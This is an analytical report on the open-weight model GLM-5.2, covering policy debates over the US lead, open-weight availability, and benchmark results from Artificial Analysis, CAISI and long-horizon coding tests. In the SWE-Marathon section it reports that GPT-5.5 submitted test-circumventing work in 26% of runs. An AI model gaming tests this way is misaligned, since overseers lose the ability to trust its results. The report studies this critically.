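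Earlier in June, Sacks had put the American lead at six to nine months, and The Next Web (2026) treated the podcast remark as a striking change from that estimate. The two statements may be compatible, because Sacks said "currently available", and the government had taken Fable 5 off the market by the time he spoke. GLM-5.2 could have matched every model on sale while American companies kept a lead of several months with models that the public could not use. On that reading, the government's removal of Fable 5 produced part of the parity.

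On American rules, Sacks concluded that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down." He was thinking of GPT-5.6 as well as Fable 5. The White House had asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), and Sacks warned that the country departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". In July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, he said that bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models were also mistakes. He still believed the United States would win the race if it kept to Trump's policies, including support for exports, according to his statement in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

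His argument is reasonable as a warning. If the lead is only a few months, a delay of a few weeks uses up a noticeable part of it. But GLM-5.2 is poor evidence that regulation caused China to catch up, because Z.ai had finished the model by the time the government shut down Fable 5. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, made a similar objection to another of Sacks's posts. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, he agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation was the reason. Marcus wants the United States to consider working with China on AI instead of starting a new cold war.

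If Z.ai could build a model close to the best despite being on the Entity List since January 2025, one might also conclude that export controls on chips have failed. This argument is separate from Sacks's point about rules for American companies. Judging it requires knowing which chips Z.ai used and how much better the model would have been with more of them.

### A lead that America could keep

The rival view is that GLM-5.2 is strong but clearly behind the frontier. CAISI's judgement that it was probably the most capable freely downloadable model fits this view, since it ranks GLM-5.2 only against other open models. Mowshowitz wrote that release dates could put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, but only if one ignored its missing features, its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks, and the whole class of models to which Mythos 5 belongs. He treats an open model's benchmark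 scores as an upper limit on its ability, and he noticed that GLM-5.2 did worse on tests that are harder for developers to prepare for. Before the release, he had thought the gap was larger than people said and growing. He wrote that GLM-5.2 undid "a good chunk of that" but "still is not especially close".

Mowshowitz is also convinced that Z.ai distilled the model from Claude, because the model often calls itself Claude and writes like Claude. If so, he argues, comparisons make the gap look smaller than it is, because a distilled model does best on common tasks and on tasks that resemble benchmarks. The evidence is suggestive at most, since text written by Claude is now common on the web and a model might pick up both habits there. The newsletter Latent Space noted that Anthropic did not include Z.ai when it accused several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in February.

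Anthropic had set out the strategic version of the lag view a month before the release, in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. It argues that computing power has produced most past gains in AI, and that America and its allies have far more of it than China. Anthropic cites one analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of NVIDIA's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It doubts that clever methods can make up for missing chips, because finding such methods takes many experiments, which also need chips. It also expects the side with more computing power to pull further ahead as AI models do more of the research themselves.

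Anthropic credits Chinese companies with world-class talent but says they have stayed only months behind by illicit or evasive means. It says they use American chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in data centres abroad, which export rules allow because they cover only the sale of chips, and that they distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped both practices, they could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. It wants democracies to use that time to set the rules for powerful AI, and expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without enough safety work.

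A good Chinese model does not refute this argument, because Anthropic expected Chinese companies to stay close for as long as the loopholes remained open. But this also makes the argument hard to test, since a Chinese success counts as proof of loopholes and a failure as proof that the controls work. Evidence that Z.ai had reached this level without either American chips or distillation would seriously weaken the argument. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it, since Chinese open models compete with the ones it sells.

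Sacks and Anthropic disagree about regulation, but both want America to stay ahead and the world to use American AI. Anthropic's paper recommended promoting exports of American AI. Four weeks later, the US government barred Anthropic from providing its best models to any foreigner.

### Weights that nobody can withdraw

Z.ai itself linked its launch to that order. On 13 June its chief scientist, Tang Jie, announced on X that GLM-5.2 was "fully open" and regretted that access to frontier models had been "abruptly cut off for non-technical reasons". Subscribers would get the model at 5:21, "at this special moment", according to the copy of his post in the online discussion *GLM 5.2 Is Out*. Anthropic had also received the order at 5:21, so Z.ai almost certainly chose the minute as a reply, though it may have chosen the day for other reasons.

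The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* argued that anyone who builds on a closed model can be cut off by the company that runs it or by that company's government. According to the article, few customers had treated this as a serious risk before it happened in June, but the main attraction of open weights was now "supply certainty", rather than low cost or the freedom to adapt them, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy on the customer's own machines. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing, likewise told Reuters that developers increasingly saw "significant risk" in relying solely on closed American models.

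The Context acknowledges that this certainty leaves the customer responsible for hardware, legal compliance and safety. It applies only to people who run the weights themselves or can move them to another host. On 13 June, Z.ai offered only a subscription to its own service, which it could withdraw just as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.

For most teams, the sensible course is to use a somewhat better closed model and keep an open one ready. Suppose a team gets 100 units of work a day from a closed model and 90 from an open one. The closed model would produce less over a year only if outages stopped all work for more than 36 days. Fable 5 was unavailable for about half that time, and its users could switch to Opus 4.8. The Context recommends roughly the same arrangement, and the software engineer James Whitford (2026) chose it in *GLM-5.2 vs Claude Opus* after having both models build the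 same game. He kept Opus 4.8 as his main model because it was faster and its game worked better, but he gave GLM-5.2 a permanent place beside it because "weights you can download can't be taken away". The calculation changes for a customer who could lose access permanently or would need months to switch.

The same permanence worries people who study misuse, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. TBPN's *Another Open Source AI Debate* says hackers can run open models "in the shadows". Anthropic's paper warns that any government or group could then get help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

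### Where the views part

Several of these views are compatible. An open model can reach a fixed threshold of usefulness while still lagging behind a moving frontier. If Opus 4.5 was good enough for daily agent work in November 2025, an open model that matched it in June 2026 was also good enough, though it came seven months later. Lambert holds both views in the same essay. Whitford believes the closed model is better but still wants the open one in reserve. The arguments for access and for concern about misuse both start from the fact that nobody can recall the weights.

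The claim that GLM-5.2 has matched closed models conflicts with the claim that it lags behind them, at least when both refer to the same models. Deciding which claim is right requires knowing how GLM-5.2 performs on tests that Z.ai could not prepare for. Whether it meets Lambert's threshold depends on whether it can finish long jobs without constant help and on what it costs, including all the tokens it uses. Anthropic's plan for keeping the lead depends on where Z.ai got its chips and whether it trained GLM-5.2 on Claude's answers. The dispute over open release depends mainly on how much GLM-5.2 adds to what an attacker could already do.

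## How capable the model is: the Artificial Analysis ranking and government tests

Two outside organisations tested GLM-5.2 broadly in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis published its result on the day the weights came out, and CAISI published a longer assessment a month later. Both ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models. It was three to four months behind the best closed models by Artificial Analysis' scores, but about six months behind by CAISI's.

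### How the Intelligence Index arrives at 51

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 16 June, uses nine evaluations. One of them, AA-Omniscience, contributes two scores, one for how many facts the model gets right and one for how rarely it makes up an answer. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 points with reasoning effort set to Max, and lists its result on each evaluation.

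| Evaluation | What it tests | Weight | GLM-5.2 | Gain over GLM-5.1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office and professional work | 20% | Elo 1524 | about 250 (estimate) | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding and other command-line work | 16% | 78% | 16 | 12.5 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Using tools to handle banking requests | 14% | 27% | 15 | 3.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12% | 40% | 12 | 4.8 |
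| SciCode | Programming for science | 8% | 50% | 7 | 4.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 8% | 25.1% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not inventing answers | 4% | 71.9% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6% | 89% | 3 | 5.3 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% | 71% | 9 | 4.3 |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 6% | 21% | 16 | 1.3 |

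The points in the last column are each result multiplied by its weight. To include an Elo score in a percentage average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, according to its *GLM-5.2 (max)*. This turns 1524 into 51.2%. The points add up to 51, so the published results account for the whole score.

Half of the index's weight goes to the first three rows, where the model works as an agent. A model can therefore score well without knowing a great many facts, as GLM-5.2 did.

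GLM-5.1 had scored 40 on the same version, 11 points less than GLM-5.2. About two-thirds of the improvement came from agent work, the kind of task that Z.ai had trained the model for. Terminal-Bench accounted for 2.6 points and the banking test for 2.1. The published gains leave about 2.5 points unexplained, which can only have come from GDPval-AA v2, and the estimate of 250 in the table is based on that remainder. Artificial Analysis singled out scientific reasoning as the biggest improvement, and the CritPt score rose sharply, from about 5% to 21%. But CritPt has a small weight, and together with Humanity's Last Exam it added only 2.4 points.

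The model's tendency to hallucinate, or make up facts, hardly changed, with the hallucination rate falling from 29.4% for GLM-5.1 to 28.1% for GLM-5.2. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Out of 100 questions, GLM-5.2 answered about 25 correctly and 21 incorrectly, so almost half of its answers were wrong, and it declined the other 54. GLM-5.1 answered about 24 correctly and 22 incorrectly.

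These questions are hard, and a model that gets more of them right doesn't necessarily decline more of the rest. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July, got 46% right but gave a wrong answer to 51% of the rest, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GLM-5.2 gets fewer right and declines more often. Wrong answers may not matter much to a programmer whose tests will catch them, but someone using the model to look up facts is better off giving it a search tool.

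### What a ten-point lead in office work means

GDPval-AA carries the most weight and produced one of the most quoted results, that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.5. It uses 220 tasks that OpenAI developed with professionals in 44 occupations. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the model gets a command line and a web browser and has to produce documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness, Stirrup, which it developed. AI judges then compare two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which, and these comparisons determine the Elo scores. Version 2 rotates the judges among several leading models and raises the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250.

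GLM-5.2 scored 1524 and GPT-5.5 scored 1514. If d is the difference between two Elo scores, the higher-scoring model should win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This gives 51.4% for d = 10. Artificial Analysis accurately called the two models "effectively level". A ten-point difference also moves the Intelligence Index by only 0.1.

Even the order of the two models isn't stable. Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.1, published on the same day, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1531, and by that figure GLM-5.2 would win 49% of the time. A month later, the company listed GLM-5.2 at 1514 and GPT-5.5 at 1494, which means GLM-5.2 would win 53% of the time. Elo scores shift as new models and comparisons are added, even if the two models don't change.

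DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1328, so GLM-5.2 should beat it in about three out of four comparisons. GLM-5.2 should win about 34% of comparisons against Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1638, and about 16% against Claude Fable 5, which scored 1818. In this kind of work, GLM-5.2 had caught up with OpenAI's best public model but not with Anthropic's.

Artificial Analysis sets human performance at 1000, so the formula implies that GLM-5.2 would beat human work 95% of the time. Clients seem unlikely to agree. AI judges may favour qualities that AI models are good at producing, such as tidy formatting and complete coverage. All the models in the ranking would benefit from that, so the comparisons between models are probably more trustworthy than the comparison with people.

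### Third, fourth, and the older score of 50

On version 4.1, GLM-5.2's 51 put it well ahead of the previous open-weight leaders, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both had 44, and of Kimi K2.6, which had 43. It also beat a closed model from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46. Above it were GPT-5.5 with 55, Opus 4.8 with 56 and Fable 5 with 60. (Fable 5's score includes some answers from Opus 4.8, its fallback for blocked requests.)

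GLM-5.2 was therefore fourth counting Fable 5 and third without it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranked it third "among all currently available models", which left out Fable 5. Both counts leave out older models from the same companies. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same index, calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached about GLM-5.2's level 3.4 months earlier. The shorter estimate of the lag comes from this calculation. It is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found for the best open-weight models since January 2026.

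In February, Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5 a score of 50 on version 4.0 of its index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 four months later on version 4.1, which is harder, so the one-point difference is not a reliable measure of progress between the two models. For version 4.1, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because leading models had nearly mastered it. It also adopted more difficult versions of the command-line and tool-use tests and changed the index's weights.

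The effect is visible in models that appear in both versions, and it doesn't require any change in the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) has the April scores. GPT-5.5 went from 60 to 55, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 52 to 44, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 57 to 46 and Kimi K2.6 from 54 to 43. Kimi K2.6 also dropped from two points above DeepSeek V4 Pro to one point below it.

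The new version also made open-weight models look further behind. In April, the best of them trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the old version. On version 4.1, the same generation of models trailed it by 11 points, and GLM-5.2 then cut the gap to 4. GLM-5.2 therefore narrowed the gap by 7 points on the same set of tests, not the 2 points that comparing the April and June gaps would suggest.

Version 4.0 had changed the scale even more, lowering top scores from 73 to about 50, VentureBeat reported. Raschka (2026) therefore lists the version and date next to each index score in his gallery of model designs.

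### What CAISI tested

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It ran GLM-5.2's compressed FP8 weights with Z.ai's recommended settings and the highest level of reasoning. It tested versions of the closed models that differ slightly from those the public can buy, with the companies' external filters switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores.

To compare models overall, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

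p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. Because each task has its own difficulty, an easy test that every model passes does little to separate them. CAISI can also compare models that didn't all take the same tests. It then set the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it 10 times in 11.

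On this scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. The table shows CAISI's results outside cybersecurity, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
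| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |

The three mathematics tests use advanced high-school problems, and all four models get at least 95% of them right, so these tests are too easy to show which model is best. GPQA Diamond has nearly the same problem. Almost all of the table's evidence about the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models comes from the two software tests and, to a lesser extent, FrontierScience.

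GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are also very close in CAISI's tests, although Artificial Analysis had them 7 points apart. None of the differences between them in CAISI's table is clearly larger than the margins of error. DeepSeek is slightly ahead on two tests, while GLM-5.2 scored higher in cybersecurity. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model, which fits the evidence better than the rankings that put it far ahead.

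A single ability score also hides how uneven the model's performance is. The method assumes that a given difference in ability changes the odds by the same factor on every task. But GPT-5.5's odds of passing a test case are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, gaps of about 60 and 280 points in CAISI's units. The description "similar to GPT-5.2" averages over gaps like these, so a user whose work resembles one of the tests would find that test's result more useful.

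### PortBench and Z.ai's claim

Z.ai said in its release post that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI quotes this claim and disagrees, mainly because of PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and significantly below Opus 4.6, a model from February.

PortBench, an unpublished benchmark created by CAISI, tests how well a model can rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. For example, the model might get a Python program that finds duplicate files and have to rewrite it in Rust with the same options and error messages. CAISI then runs test cases that the model has not seen and records the share that the new version passes.

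The most damaging explanation for the low score would be contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 489 real problems from 12 well-known GitHub projects, and their fixes are public, while the PortBench tasks are available only within CAISI. There is some general evidence that public availability matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The same pattern would be expected if Z.ai distilled Claude, as Mowshowitz suspects.

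For GLM-5.2 itself the evidence is mixed. If the model had simply memorised public answers, it should fall further behind Opus 4.8 on the private test, PortBench, than on the public one, SWE-Bench Verified. It does in percentage points, by 19 compared with 12, but these are misleading near the top of a scale, where there is less room for improvement. Opus 4.8's odds of passing a test case are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GLM-5.2 does much worse on PortBench only in comparison with GPT-5.5. The same is true of Opus 4.8, which beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but loses to it by 17 points on PortBench. That could mean that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at translating programs, or that Anthropic's models have a similar advantage on the public test.

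GLM-5.2 has also done well on a private test, where memorised answers can't explain its score. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Briefcase, in which agents prepare spreadsheets, presentations and memos for business projects. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 1,266, behind Fable 5 (1,587) and Opus 4.8 (1,356) but ahead of every other model, including GPT-5.5.

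In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase to its index and gave more weight to private tests "to prevent gaming". It says the next version raised the share of evaluations with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%.

The choice of tasks probably explains more of the disagreement. Z.ai trained its models on reported software problems and the changes that fixed them, which resemble the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. Rewriting a whole tool differs because the model has to reproduce every behaviour of the original, including ones that nobody mentions. GLM-5.2 did beat Opus 4.8 at building web pages, a third kind of task. It scored 1,593 points in Code Arena's blind votes by human users, more than any version of Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5.5. Fable 5, with 1,654, would win about 59% of comparisons against it. Z.ai's claim is therefore true only of some kinds of coding, which Z.ai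 did not specify.

The harness can also change the results. CAISI ran its coding agents in a simple loop from Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, while many programmers who praised GLM-5.2 had used it in Claude Code. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the harness, instructions and token budget. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that only tells the model how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

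The budget may have hurt GLM-5.2 in particular. CAISI allowed a million "weighted" tokens for each PortBench task. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and all input, including text that the harness sends again at every step, counts another 2%. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and receives 20 million in total would use 792,000 weighted tokens. A model that reasons at length reaches the limit sooner, and GLM-5.2 wrote more tokens per task than its open-weight rivals in Artificial Analysis' tests. CAISI doesn't report how often models reached the limit.

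Still, all the models used the same loop and the same budget, which is close to Z.ai's own condition of similar token consumption. To close the 19-point gap, a better harness would have to help GLM-5.2 much more than it helped Opus 4.8. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is about three times its standard error if the margins in the table are standard errors, as they are in CAISI's charts.

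Outsiders can't check a private test, which is one reason for caution. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also put Z.ai on the Entity List, and its finding of a six-month American lead suits American policy. But its report also confirms several of GLM-5.2's strengths, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can check its results on public tests. PortBench is good evidence against the claim that GLM-5.2 equals Opus 4.8 at software in general, but it is a single test of one kind of task and can't establish by itself how far behind the model is elsewhere.

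### How long the lead lasted

GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models for about six weeks. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. It scored 57 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, 6 points more than GLM-5.2, but at first it was available only through Moonshot's own service. Moonshot promised to release the weights on 27 July (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). If it kept to that date, GLM-5.2 had been the best model to download for 41 days. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, so a company whose server was just large enough for GLM-5.2 could not simply switch.

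Cheaper and smaller models were also catching up. By 17 July, two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, also scored 51 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, Willison (2026) was amazed that Qwen 3.8 27B scored only one point below GLM-5.2 with about a twenty-eighth as many parameters. Small models may really have improved that fast, or they may do well on these nine evaluations and still be less useful in other work.

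GLM-5.2's score was 53 by then, though its weights hadn't changed since June. Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved to version 4.1.1 of its index on 6 August, with newer AI models as graders and a corrected banking test. It reported that most scores changed by less than a point, so GLM-5.2 seems to have gained a little more than most.

Z.ai's successor, GLM-5.3, followed on 18 August with a score of 60, level with Kimi K3, whose score had risen since July. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai gained the 7 points over GLM-5.2 purely by training the existing model further, so GLM-5.2 had evidently not reached the limit of its design. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 that month, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 scored 61. GLM-5.3 therefore trailed the top model by 3 points, whereas GLM-5.2 had trailed Fable 5 by 9. Z.ai initially withheld the weights, so Kimi K3 remained the strongest downloadable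 model.

Scores from the autumn are lower only because the index became harder again. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October, it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows that this was on version 4.3.2. On version 5, from November, GLM-5.3 scores 32 instead of 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*. Version 5 includes only four of the nine evaluations behind GLM-5.2's score of 51, all in revised form, and Artificial Analysis now reports GDPval-AA separately.

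Artificial Analysis's Progress Index puts models from different dates on one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed ones with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. The lag increases daily until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it had grown to 93 days. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

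## Whether it can carry out long coding jobs on its own

Z.ai designed GLM-5.2 for coding jobs that take an agent hours. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, a company speaker described agents that work through the night, survive interruptions and still reach their goal. Terminal-Bench, the main coding test in the Intelligence Index, can't show whether GLM-5.2 does this, because top agents finish most of its tasks within an hour (Desai, Hu and colleagues, *SWE-Marathon*, 2026). The evidence has to come from longer tests and from people who used the model.

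### Why length makes a job harder

If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing 129 steps is 0.99¹²⁹, or 27%. The median job in SWE-Marathon, a benchmark by Desai and colleagues, takes 2,347 steps. To finish half of the jobs of that length, an agent could make at most one fatal mistake in about 3,400 steps on average.

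Real agents do better than this because they can notice and fix mistakes. If the same agent caught nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of completing all 129 steps would rise to 88%. A lot therefore depends on how well an agent checks its own work. Desai and colleagues analysed 526 failed runs and found signs of inadequate checking in all but two. In 42% of the failures the agent handed in code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time.

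Long jobs also fill the context window. The median SWE-Marathon run used 7.6 million tokens, mostly text that the harness resent at each step. Across all runs, the models wrote only about 0.5% of the total. One harness had to summarise earlier material in 71 runs, none of which passed, compared with 8.9% of its other runs. Harder jobs need more summaries, so the summaries may not have caused the failures, but a million-token window should reduce the need for them.

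Agents also get stuck. One repeated the same tool call 877 times in a row. Z.ai's GitHub page for *GLM-5* and its successors describes a milder version of this problem, in which earlier models made quick gains with familiar techniques and then stopped improving, even with more time.

The research group METR measures how long a task an AI agent can handle, based on how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long experts need for more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by timing them, then has an agent try the same tasks and fits a curve relating the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance. Both measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long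 the agent can keep running.

METR's results also show the limits of the calculation that treats steps as independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks are beyond a model's ability, so retrying them doesn't help.

Lambert's threshold was an open model that worked as well as Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. On METR's measure, GLM-5.2 would need a time horizon at least as long as Opus 4.5's, preferably at an 80% success rate as well as at 50%, because someone who delegates work every day needs better than even odds. METR added Opus 4.5 to its list in December 2025 but had published no figure for GLM-5.2 by early September 2026.

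### Four tests of long coding work

The table shows the scores that Z.ai published in *GLM-5.2-FP8*. The three outside teams ran GLM-5.2 at maximum effort with its full context window.

| Benchmark | Who tested GLM-5.2 | What the score measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Proximal | "Dominance" over other models | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
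| PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench's own team | Average score of the models the agent trained | 34.3 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | Share of runs that passed | 13 | 1 | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSWE | Z.ai | Share of runs that passed | 46.2 | 18 | 58 | 70 |

**FrontierSWE** sets open-ended technical problems, such as making a compiler produce faster code or training a model to predict proteins. Agents work for an average of 11 hours per task and fail almost every task, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. Prime Intellect helped design a task in which the agent has to speed up part of an IBM language model. The agents generally understood the model's structure, but most couldn't make that part much faster while keeping the output correct. Only two runs came close to the speed human engineers had reached.

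Because there were so few complete successes, Proximal ranked models by dominance, which appears to be the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. The 11 scores listed by CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmarks, average 50%, which fits this definition if every comparison has one winner and one loser. By this measure, an agent that gets a third of the way to the target speed would beat one that gets a quarter of the way, even though both fail the task.

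The Decoder described GLM-5.2 as "just one percentage point behind the latest Opus model". The gap was 0.7 points, so out of a thousand comparisons with the field, Opus 4.8 would win about seven more than GLM-5.2. The gap doesn't measure how many tasks either model solved or which did better head to head. Dominance scores also depend on which models are compared. In CodeSOTA's table, which doesn't include GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 has 83% and GPT-5.5 has 79%, several points more than in Z.ai's table. The result does show that GLM-5.2 belonged with the leading closed models on these tasks, while GLM-5.1 lost most of its comparisons.

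Proximal has since changed the test. Version 2, from September, has 34 tasks and a limit of 20 hours. Its main figure is the average score over five attempts, from 0 to 100% (Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*). These scores measure how much of the work an agent completed, so they are not comparable with 74.4.

**PostTrainBench** tests whether an agent can do a piece of AI research. The agent gets a small language model that has learned only to continue text, and has ten hours on one H100 processor to train it to do as well as possible on a given test, such as competition mathematics. In March, *PostTrainBench* (2026) reported an average of 23.2% for the best agent and 51.1% for the versions that the small models' own developers had trained. GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, well above the best agent in March but far below the developers' versions.

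*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says that GLM-5.2 led all models on this test, but Z.ai's own table puts Opus 4.8 first, three points ahead of GLM-5.2. That gap may not mean much, because an agent's results can vary widely from one part of the benchmark to another. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on automating such training, one of the small models scored 0 on a test of calling software functions with Kimi K3 as the agent and 93.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model did better at school mathematics with Kimi K3 than with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

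**SWE-Marathon** has 20 tasks, each of which would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One task is to write a C compiler in the programming language Rust, and 896 tests compare its behaviour with that of an established compiler. Another is to build a working copy of the chat program Slack. Agents have two to ten hours, and a run counts only if the result passes every required check, so partial work earns no credit.

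Desai and colleagues gave each pairing of model and harness five attempts at each of 20 tasks, or 100 runs. If Abundant AI did the same for GLM-5.2, the model beat GPT-5.5 by a single run. The standard error of a 13% score is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 100), or 3.4 points, so the two models are statistically tied. The gap to Opus 4.8 is more than twice its standard error and probably real, although 20 tasks are a small sample of software work. Z.ai concedes in its release post that GLM-5.2 "still has room to grow" here.

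GPT-5.5's score of 12% is low partly because, in 26% of its runs, it submitted work designed to get around the tests, and the benchmark's checks caught every case. GLM-5.2's improvement over GLM-5.1, from one successful run to 13, is too large to be chance. However, GLM-5.1 ran in a plain harness with a context window of about 200,000 tokens, so differences in setup may account for some of the improvement.

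**DeepSWE**, from the company Datacurve, has the shortest tasks of the four. It has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects. In one task, the agent must make a command-line library read settings from a file and decide which setting to use when two conflict. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training, as Epoch AI notes.

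DeepSWE is the only one of the four tests that Z.ai ran itself, and Datacurve's own result largely confirms Z.ai's. On 20 June, the leaderboard of DeepSWE (2026) listed GLM-5.2 at 44%, with a margin of 2 points, Opus 4.8 at 59% and GPT-5.5 at 67%. All models used the same simple harness. GLM-5.2 needed 129 steps on average, while GPT-5.5 needed 82. These results are hard to reconcile with FrontierSWE, where GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 may be good at improving a solution over many hours but less reliable at getting every detail of a specified change right. It trailed GPT-5.5 by a similar amount on CAISI's PortBench, which also requires exact behaviour.

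Z.ai's release post concludes from the three longest tests that the million-token window "has translated into practical long-horizon delivery capability". None of the tests isolates the window's effect, because nobody ran GLM-5.2 with a smaller one. Z.ai's other results suggest that much of the improvement came from training. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.2 had at most 400,000 tokens of context but solved more than twice as many tasks as GLM-5.1. On Terminal-Bench, it gained 17.5 points with a window of 256,000 tokens, hardly more than its predecessor's limit.

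### The same model in a different harness

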